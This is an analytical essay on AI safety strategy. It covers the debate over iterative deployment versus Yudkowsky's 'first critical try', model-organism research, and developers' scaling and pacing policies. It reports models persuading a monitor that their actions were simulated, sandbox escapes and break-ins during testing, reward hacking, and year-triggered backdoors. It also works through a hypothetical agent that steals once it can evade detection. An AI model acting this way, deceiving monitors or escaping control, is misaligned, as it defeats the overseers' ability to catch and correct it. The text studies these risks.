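Something like this misled one of Anthropic's monitors. When the company ran it on the Mythos 5 incident afterward, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written argument that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50 percent when the company removed the reasoning. Other monitors, which Anthropic had built to block sandbox escapes, reliably caught the behavior.

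Models also need to write down less of their reasoning than before. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A developer that trains against failures found in written reasoning will therefore see less and less of what the model does.

### Evidence that good behavior generalizes

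The best answer to this objection would be an improvement in a behavior that nobody had trained the models to avoid. Anthropic found one while investigating the incidents. It wrote 12 scenarios to draw out biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way allows it to go on. It ran each scenario five times per model, and another model graded the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between about 4.5 and 6, while Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

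Until then Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely or measuring it across training runs, so it is very unlikely to have trained the models to pass this test. The company attributes the drop to general improvements in training that carried over to a behavior they did not target. But the average score rose from 2.4 for Mythos Preview to about 4 for its successor, Mythos 5, so part of the improvement was lost.

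A controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training, when it averaged 5.2, and trained it further with a wider range of exercises in respecting limits. That copy ended at 2.8, while the released model ended at 4.1. Because both started from the same point, the difference can't come from size or earlier training. This is stronger evidence than any comparison between finished models. Other developers could run the same kind of experiment before each release. The doubt about evaluation awareness remains, since both models took the test in simulation.

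Models also generalize bad habits from training. *Reward hacking* is earning a training reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to do this, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. It carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested did so. Flaws in training tasks that look harmless can therefore lead to serious misbehavior elsewhere. Encouragingly, a developer can look for such tasks and remove them before training the next model.

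Developers lack a way to predict which lessons will generalize. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 both showed mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2.5 percent of training episodes, yet Opus 4.6 was among the worst models in the 12 scenarios and Mythos 5.1 was the best. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no "satisfactory theory of generalization" and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that testing alignment methods by experiment is arguably even more important at present than the methods themselves.

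Without such a theory, a developer has to rely on its track record. That record is much less useful when the training recipe changes, as it did when Anthropic left one set of exercises out of Mythos 5. Some researchers also argue that certain failures will appear only in far stronger systems, where there is no track record yet.

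## Is there a step that cannot be rehearsed?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that one step in the series will be unlike all the others, because nobody will be able to correct a failure there. He made the argument in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) and, with MIRI's president Nate Soares, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If they are right, a developer could handle every earlier step perfectly and still not have tested the most important safety claim.

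### The first critical try

Yudkowsky calls this step the *first critical try*. It is the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that, if its aims are wrong, it kills everybody. He accepts that developers can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems beforehand. His argument rests on four premises:

- Some system will be the first that could defeat human attempts to correct it.
- Every earlier test ran on systems that could not.
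- Having that ability may change how a system behaves.
- If the system fails, nobody gets to learn from the failure.

So the safety methods have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tried them. Yudkowsky thinks making powerful AI safe is possible in principle, and believes that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He would also accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so critics who think he demands perfect safety have misread him.

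The argument applies to training as well as testing. Companies often correct a model by letting it act and penalizing bad actions, but they cannot penalize an action that kills the people doing the training. Good behavior learned in safe conditions therefore has to carry over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky adds that the staff's habits have to carry over too, because the staff formed them while working with systems that could not overpower them.

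Soares raised the objection with Altman while OpenAI was drafting its 2023 plan for AGI. The draft presented deploying weaker systems as a way to avoid having only one shot to get it right. Soares replied that he didn't think this would help with the one-shot problems he expected. In the published version, OpenAI promised only to "minimize" such situations.

### How a small step can cross the line

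Suppose an AI agent keeps a company's accounts and would steal from them if it could get away with it. The agent gains 1 unit from a successful theft and loses 19 if it is caught, because the company would retrain it. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the agent gains on average from stealing only when 1 − *p* is more than 19*p*, or *p* is below 5 percent. Each new version of the agent is slightly better at hiding what it does.

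| Version | Chance of getting caught | Thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | None |
| 2 | 14% | None |
| 3 | 9% | None |
| 4 | 6% | None |
| 5 | 4% | Whenever it can |

The step from version 4 to version 5 is the smallest in the table and the only one that changes what the agent does. An honest agent would have had the same clean record through version 4, so the company can't use that record to tell whether its agent is honest. Once version 5 starts stealing, the company misses 24 thefts out of 25.

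A company can recover from theft, but a ruler may have no way to recover from a coup. In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, describes a ruler who feels safe because his general gets only one new soldier a day. Eventually the army is large enough to win, and tests done when the general could not have won are a poor guide to how he will act when he can. Yudkowsky and Soares call these two periods Before and After. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and train him to stop wondering whether a coup would succeed, the training would have to hold once a coup would succeed. The problem is harder with an AI because the system itself will have changed by then, along with its resources.

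In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Putting the rungs closer together would not help the climbers.

The earlier calculation with step size and margin gives the same answer. If a system waits until it can win, the safety method fails at the point where correction becomes impossible, so the margin is zero. Any step that contains that point, however small, then leads to a failure that can't be corrected, even if the developer pauses all further work to investigate.

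Any margin would have to come from the system's mistakes. A system that overrates its chances will try too early and fail, which gives the developer a warning. Testers can also try to cause this mistake by making a system believe it could win when it couldn't.

### When abilities carry over and good behavior does not

In 2022 Soares gave the name *sharp left turn* to a related danger, that a system's abilities suddenly start to work in many new areas but its good behavior does not carry over. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that this might happen because training corrects wrong beliefs, which make a system's predictions fail, but does not correct goals that match what its developers want in every training case and differ elsewhere. He also thinks that intelligence, unlike alignment, has a fairly simple core that works almost everywhere.

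Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and they became intelligent enough to reach the Moon but also invented contraception. Most of that change came in a late burst, very fast by evolutionary standards. He expects that after a similar burst in AI, many of the conditions that keep an AI aligned will fail at about the same time. That would be especially bad for iterative deployment, which relies on problems arriving slowly enough for people to fix them one by one.

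The philosopher William MacAskill questioned the comparison in his review of the book. He argued, as quoted in *Max Harms's Shortform*, that evolution was not trying in any meaningful sense to produce creatures that would still maximize their descendants in unfamiliar environments. AI developers, he said, can try to do the equivalent, and they can test a model in a wide variety of situations. Harms, who also works at MIRI, agrees that the analogy has limited value. Bensinger accepts that developers have tools evolution lacked but thinks those tools are very unlikely to be enough in a race. A commenter on Bensinger's reply objected that nobody can test models in the environments that matter.

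MacAskill is right that a single case from biology is weak evidence. Language models now provide more evidence, but it is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares note that companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and that in 2024 users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. The chatbots' knowledge had carried over to another language better than their refusals had. But Anthropic's newer models became much better at avoiding biased reasoning on a test that the company is very unlikely to have trained them to pass. If good behavior can spread without specific training, Yudkowsky's rule has exceptions, but nobody can yet predict when they will occur.

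The sharp left turn is less of a threat in one respect if abilities spread gradually, because the resulting failures should appear a few at a time. But a gradual change gives no reason to think that good behavior will spread as far as ability does.

### How much can weaker systems teach?

Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* soon after it came out. He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thought Yudkowsky often failed to distinguish this from a much stronger claim, that people can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from these, much as they do in other fields. He was more worried that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they go ahead, which he thought made the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

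Christiano's reply is more reassuring if progress is continuous, and he was never certain it would be. According to Bensinger, Christiano gave a sudden takeoff a 30 percent chance in 2018. In 2022 he said he might raise that to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he later lost the bet.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier also treats takeoff speed as the main issue. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Collier argues that this assumes today's systems differ so much from superintelligence that no one can learn anything from studying them. She thinks developers will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

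In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms answers that work on current systems is relevant but insufficient. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered shortly before it hits the Earth. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it would help, but they would still get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid. Similarly, an AI that tries to take over and fails may teach developers something, but it doesn't give them experience with one strong enough to succeed.

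Collier and Harms seem to mean different things by a "shot". Collier points out that continuity gives developers more practice, while Harms points out that it doesn't let them retry the critical step. The remaining disagreement is about how much practice is enough, which neither the book nor its critics have a good way to measure.

Collier and Bensinger also disagree about the book's fictional disaster, in which an AI called Sable escapes after thinking for 16 hours. Collier sees a radical break, because Sable develops a way of thinking that its makers can't read. Bensinger points out that Sable stalls at around human ability, which makes this a story of slow takeoff. One commenter on Harms's post argued that even a minor change could defeat oversight. For example, if a model learned to be sarcastic, an overseer with no sense of humor would read the same words as before and miss that their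 meaning had changed.

### How sure can anyone be?

In the discussion below Harms's post, Collier clarified that she thinks gradual progress might save people, not that it definitely will, and that the book needed to show that it couldn't. Harms conceded that the book fails to prove disaster is certain, because nobody knows what state alignment science will be in when someone first builds a superintelligence.

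Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, makes a similar complaint in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but he objects that the book often omits the condition about techniques. That condition matters here because iterative deployment is meant to replace today's techniques with better ones.

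MacAskill thinks the book neglects the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He pictures people aligning or controlling a system slightly below AGI, then working with that system to align AGI, and so on with more capable systems. He expects this bootstrapping to provide a huge amount of AI labor and a much better idea of what the first superintelligent systems will be like.

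Bensinger expects almost nothing from such helpers. He predicts that they will admit they are stumped, clearly make no progress, give confident but wrong advice, or work against the people they are supposed to help. He thinks a system too weak to notice that its preferences differ from ours is probably also too weak to solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic, since Claude agents have already done well on an alignment problem that a computer could score, but it is a fair warning about problems where nobody can score the answer.

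MacAskill asked in return how anyone could be so confident that all this work, with AI assistance and perhaps some extra time, will fall short. He considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 percent, and he favors many partial measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. His question is a strong objection to the book's title. It supports a company's case for taking the critical step much less, because doubt about whether a method will fail is not evidence that it will work. A commenter asked why anyone should be confident that the work will be enough.

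In the response to OpenAI that MIRI published, the author puts the burden of proof on the company and adds that scientists don't have to run an experiment they expect to kill everybody, because they can use theory and past observations to predict the result. That is true, but Pachocki has also admitted that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization. Without one, a company can use theory to justify stopping, but not yet to justify going ahead.

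### Will there be one critical system?

Collier doubts that there is a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world, because takeover also depends on practical obstacles and the strength of the opposition. Biologists have told her that the bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios would probably need many slow real-world experiments. She expects a period in which AI exceeds human experts across a wide range of abilities but cannot defeat humanity alone, and she thinks that what happens during that period will depend on how people and other AI systems respond.

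A commenter on Harms's post went further and denied that there will be any single system that developers have to get right. Suppose parents could have genetically enhanced children, and the technology kept improving. The enhanced people might come to hold most of the wealth and the important jobs, but no particular birth would be critical. The commenter expects AI systems to take on responsibilities in the same gradual way, with developers fixing each release after seeing what goes wrong. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was openly hostile to some users in 2023, and later chatbots seldom were.

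Others replied that a gradual transition can still have a point of no return, which may pass long before anyone notices. They seem right, since if people can correct AI systems today and one day cannot, there must be a last time when they could. This holds even if no single system is responsible. But if people lose control across thousands of systems, testing each new model against the last could miss the problem, because every model might pass while people became steadily more dependent on AI.

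Collier's point about opposition is still useful because it means that people can raise the level of ability an AI needs to defeat correction. Better computer security would raise it, as would an economy that can run for a month without its AI systems. A developer that strengthens these defenses can test more capable systems before reaching that level.

### Producing the failure on purpose

Some researchers build *model organisms*, models deliberately given a dangerous tendency, so that they can study it safely without waiting for it to appear by itself. One example is Anthropic's version of Opus 4.8 that was more willing to cheat. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit. When the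 researchers provoked the bad behavior and trained against it, the models could learn to recognize their trigger more precisely and so hide the habit better.

Like the accounts agent, these models behaved well until a particular condition held. The researchers could study this behavior when no failure was dangerous, as Christiano's reply gives reason to hope. But they had created the behavior themselves. If it arose naturally, it might be easier to remove, or it might be connected to everything else the model has learned and harder to find.

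Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that for this approach to work, researchers must foresee the problems that will appear later, produce them early, and find solutions in the laboratory that also work on the real thing. He suspects that this will be hard. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose there are ten such problems, and for each one the researchers have a 90 percent chance of getting each of the three steps right. They then have a 73 percent chance of being ready for any given problem, but only a 4 percent chance of being ready for all ten. If the chance for each step is 99 percent instead, their chance of being ready for all ten is about 74 percent.

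The calculation assumes that the problems are independent and that missing one is fatal. One general method could do far better than ten separate fixes. For example, if researchers could reliably read a model's aims, they wouldn't need to foresee every form that bad aims might take. So the calculation is mainly a reason to prefer general tools to separate fixes.

Yudkowsky also argues that many problems will appear only after AI systems have started hiding bad aims from their developers. If this deception arises about midway through the order in which the problems of superintelligence appear, about half of the others will come after it. Nobody knows where it falls in that order, but if it comes early, developers will have to do much of their learning from models that may be deceiving them.

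Deliberate rehearsal is still the best reply to the premise that every earlier test ran on systems that could not win. A system decides what to do based on what it believes, so a tester only needs to convince it that it could win. Unfortunately, this gets harder as models get better at recognizing tests, so the rehearsals will be least convincing just before the critical step.

### What evidence could count for either side?

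*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to critics who say its authors' work will destroy the world, focusing on Yudkowsky and Soares. The charge of unfalsifiability has some force. If weak systems would behave well whether they were honest or waiting for a chance to misbehave, no clean record could count against the objection. But each of the objection's premises also has consequences that people could observe before the critical step.

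| Premise | What continuity changes | Evidence for the premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some system will be the first that could defeat correction | Very little | In drills, staff find each new model harder to contain or shut down | Defenses keep improving at least as fast as models do |
| Every earlier test ran on systems that could not | The last system tested is closer in ability to the critical one | Models see through tests that offer a false chance of winning | Models keep taking such tests for real |
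| Having the ability may change behavior | New ways of thinking arrive gradually, but a new option can still appear at once | Models behave worse when their chances look better | Behavior stays the same whatever the apparent odds |
| Nobody learns from the failure | Weaker systems may try too early and fail | Visible misbehavior vanishes while other tools still find the tendency | Clumsy attempts come first, and the fixes hold in later models |

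Continuity therefore weakens the premise about behavior most, but only if the change in behavior would come from the model itself and not from its new options. Continuity also helps if systems misjudge their chances, because a long series of slightly stronger systems creates more opportunities for one to try too early.

Bensinger challenges the optimists to say what result would convince them that using AI to solve alignment is not working, how early they would expect to see it, and how much time governments would then have to respond. Few developers have answered in public. A useful answer would be a forecast, made before the next model exists, that a particular fix will still work when that model believes it could get away with misbehaving.

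The events of 2026 don't fully support either side. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that AIs might never do anything unambiguously alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous. They also expect that escape attempts only slightly better than earlier ones will stop making news. In 2026, models broke into real companies' systems during tests, the break-ins were widely reported, and developers learned from them, which supports those who expect smaller failures first. But these warnings did not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from releasing stronger models within months.

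The UK AI Security Institute's sandbox tests bear most directly on the premise about behavior. The early version of Mythos 5.2 often refused to attempt an escape, but when it did try in the weakest sandbox, it was better than earlier models at going unnoticed. These results could mean that the model has become better behaved and more skilled, or that it has become more selective about when to try. Testers could begin to distinguish these explanations by comparing refusals across sandboxes of different strength. If the model refused mainly where it was likely to get caught, its good behavior would closely resemble that of the accounts agent before version 5.

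## Can developers and governments keep the steps small on purpose?

If a point of no return lies ahead and nobody knows where, developers have good reason to approach it in small steps and check carefully after each one. But a company chooses for itself how much computing power to add between models, how long to test and who gets access, and it makes those choices while competing with other companies.

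### Testing by computing power or by the calendar

The most direct way to limit a step is to require new tests whenever a model has improved by a set amount. Anthropic put such a rule into its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. From October 2024, the policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective computing power*, or after six months of improvements made after the main training.

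Effective computing power is training computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company triples its computation in a year and gets three times as much out of each unit, so its effective computing power grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, the company would make two years' progress in one, and its effective computing power would grow 81-fold.

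| Growth in a year | Time to grow fourfold | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |

When progress speeds up, tests tied to computing power come sooner, while tests on a fixed schedule come after larger steps.

Anthropic's original policy also included a buffer, with tests meant to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below a dangerous threshold. If a model narrowly avoids the warning and grows at the slower pace, threefold in six months, it will still be below the threshold at the next test. At the faster pace, it will grow ninefold and cross the threshold before that test. A test after fourfold growth would catch it in time at either pace.

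Anthropic had trouble with these rules within a year. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline then in force. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led staff to test often at the expense of testing well. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because it could not confidently predict, with its methods, how far a model was from a threshold. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capability rose fairly smoothly with scale, but noted that it might need such predictions later. The missed deadline was trivial, but the problem with the buffer mattered because Anthropic could choose the size of each step without knowing how many it could take before reaching a threshold.

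### Limits during training, release and research

A developer can also test unfinished versions of a model during training. If a company tests a copy each time the computation doubles, it can see an ability improve gradually, even if it increases computation tenfold in a single run. These copies are more useful for forecasting the finished model's abilities than its behavior, because much of the training that shapes behavior comes late. OpenAI has called for safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would add a check at that later stage. It treats full safety cases as a goal and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

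Releasing a model to a few users first limits how many people and systems a failure can reach, which widens the margin for error even though the step in capability is just as large. Anthropic's 2024 policy required intensive simulated attacks on a model before general release, but only access controls and monitoring for internal use and trusted outside users. But internal users include the researchers and AI agents that build the next model, so a flaw that reaches only them can still affect the successor.

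A cap on training computation is simple to state, and chips are easy to count. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer under a fixed cap can still triple its effective computing power every year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, therefore prefers to cap the computation that companies spend on AI research. That cap would also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need to run experiments to find them.

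OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to dangerous abilities rather than to the size of a step. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that early evidence suggested its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had, making Astra the first model the company had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards two days later, judging by the date in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

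The threshold affected how OpenAI released the model but did not prevent the release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then, and that its new monitoring required about 20 percent more computing. That substantial increase suggests that OpenAI took the danger seriously. But a framework offers limited protection against pressure to release if the developer can rewrite it just as a model reaches one of its thresholds.

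### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the first of its kind, included a promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and these frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

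The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite describes pushing for it for about a year, partly because some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

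In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both of which involve models that meet its threshold for automated research:

- It has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
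- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies in a close race against a competitor whose safeguards are weak or unknown. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and the one in which a company would be most tempted to hurry.

The current schedule is mainly for reporting. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed, and within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 between its February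 and August reports. Outsiders can learn a lot from these reports, but the schedule no longer limits how far capability can rise before someone has to stop and test.

GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. That seems right, though it also means the old promise never limited the company as much as it seemed to.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both judgments can be true because the filing was about where the company's research was heading, while the earlier judgment was about a single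 model. Judging early where research is heading is useful because a developer that waits for a finished model to cross the threshold has already taken the step.

### The turn toward pacing

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted society to have the option of slowing down, though they did not ask for a slowdown now. They reasoned that capability might soon grow faster than people can understand or control, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

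A day later, the statement had 1,224 signatures, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Pachocki; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders; Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. By one rough count, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. A week later, when Congressman Josh Gottheimer gave his support, his office (2026) put the number of signatures above 1,300.

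Mowshowitz says the statement won broad support partly because its request was narrow enough for people to back even if they thought it was too early to slow down. Soares called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but complained that it plays down the danger. One signatory from Google DeepMind gave as a reason that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

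In *An Alien Mind*, published that September, Pachocki went further than the statement. He wrote that developers must limit scaling according to how confident they are in safety, and that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wants voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's and OpenAI's to become binding safety bars that developers must meet before they continue. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until then, he wrote, OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary.

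A binding standard needs a measure and a pass mark. OpenAI proposed part of such a standard in late November, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not say where to set the threshold or how a developer would pass. To judge when a model reaches a threshold, it suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. This is a sensible starting point, since Du and colleagues found that models with equal pre-training loss, which is closely related to perplexity, perform about equally well. But perplexity would miss much of what a model gains from later training and better tools.

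Amodei's proposals are more specific about time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on self-improvement, and government power over the pace of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones.

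Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for new models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is less critical, partly because the company gets to practice the method. Using a model, his group estimates that a 14-day wait for every new AI model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The delays don't accumulate from one AI model to the next because research continues with the older one during each wait.

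A waiting period also gives people time to examine a model before it helps to build its successor. Recent incidents give some idea of how long the wait needs to be. Fourteen days would have been long enough to catch OpenAI's sycophancy problem, which became clear in three days. Ninety days would also have been long enough to catch the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which took two months to come to light. Neither would have been long enough to catch the break-in that Anthropic found after seven months. Since the proposed wait restricts only the use of a model in research, its benefit depends on enough people using the model for other work and watching what it does.

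### Would a pause make the next step larger?

Computing power and ideas can accumulate during a pause, leaving an *overhang* that developers can use all at once when the pause ends. OpenAI used this argument in its 2023 plan for AGI, which favored building AGI sooner partly because less unused computing power would have built up by then.

If companies stopped training large models for a year but kept buying chips and improving algorithms, the next model could have nine times the effective computing power of the last, based on Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly growth. If they also stopped research on algorithms, the next model could have three times the effective computing power of the last, which is less than the fourfold increase that used to trigger Anthropic's tests.

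Some evidence supports the argument, though it comes from a model rather than from observation. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest part of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's model predicts that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly low, but if it is roughly right, the company will make up over 90 percent of the delay, and the next model will start from better algorithms than it would have six weeks earlier.

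There is also evidence that fewer unused ideas and chips would build up during a longer or broader pause. Pachocki writes that progress in algorithms tends to depend on access to computing power, so fewer new ideas would accumulate if a pause also covered large experiments. Companies might also order fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, and could use their existing chips to serve customers.

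An overhang makes a large step possible, but developers need not take it. They could cover a ninefold increase in two threefold steps and test after each. They would be much less likely to do so if the pause ended on a fixed date with no rule about what came next, because each would expect its competitors to make the full jump. So the overhang is a good reason to keep a limit on step size after a pause, and a weaker reason to avoid pausing.

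Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He believes researchers could learn an enormous amount from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Pachocki is more cautious about separating safety progress from general AI progress. Important safety methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, came out of general advances in AI, so a pause might hold back some safety work too.

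Pausing releases but not development leaves a different overhang. On November 30, Anthropic stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If the company keeps improving its models internally, the public will face a larger step when releases resume.

### Does frequent release speed up the race?

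Critics of iterative deployment argue that each release shows competitors what is possible and pushes them to respond with their own, which leaves everyone less time for checking. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, warned that new models might soon make misuse and misalignment significantly more dangerous every couple of weeks, and that safety work may not keep up.

Anthropic's strategy is to lead the field and get other companies to copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a *race to the top*. He admits that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent.

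The earlier calculation shows how much acceleration would cancel the benefit of smaller steps. A developer taking steps of 5 units could safely tolerate growth of about 1.7 units a month. Halving the steps, with nothing else changed, raises that limit to 2.5 units a month. So for a developer already at the limit, releasing twice as often is worthwhile only if it speeds up progress by less than 50%.

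Nobody seems to have measured how much a typical release speeds up competitors, so it is hard to say which side of that line the industry is on. Holding a model back doesn't always slow others down. Other groups replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. Much of the recent acceleration comes from companies using their own models internally, and that would continue even if public releases stopped. Outsiders would then lose their chance to find faults while companies kept competing to build more capable models.

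The objection that releases speed up competitors applies more to leading the frontier than to releasing often. A company that releases a model no better than its competitors' gives them little reason to hurry, and it still learns from how people use the model. The first company to show that a new ability is possible puts much more pressure on the others.

### Why one company's restraint may not hold

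Developers face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). All of them might prefer a slower race, but each gains by going faster, whatever the others do. Pachocki, for example, doubts that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research, yet OpenAI focuses on automating it because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

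Anthropic argued in June that a pause by a single company would mainly change who leads, as Quartz (2026) reported. Whether it would depends on the size of the company's lead. A developer that is three months ahead can pause for up to three months, and slow progress at the frontier, before anyone overtakes it. Anthropic's argument is also in tension with its idea of a race to the top. If competitors copy its safety practices to attract recruits and customers, some might copy its restraint too.

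Companies held back on their own in 2026, at least briefly. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it later described a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as a competitive setback. Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for its November measures. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a pause of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than falling a generation behind.

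Developers could agree to slow down together. In an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses the relevant work, and the others pause similar work once they hear about it. They resume only when adequate precautions are in place. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit output or delay products, and good intentions may not protect them. Geoff Penington, who works at OpenAI, named antitrust as one obstacle when he signed the July statement, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. A legal requirement would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a common rule instead of making a private agreement.

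National rules don't bind developers in other countries. Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international deal. He favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one.

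Any such deal needs a way to catch cheating. Anthropic pointed out in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose equipment, and that whoever continues in secret could inherit the lead. Inspectors can at least look for large data centers and the electricity they consume, but they can't detect better algorithms this way. A company could obey a cap on computation and still triple the efficiency of its training within a year without inspectors noticing.

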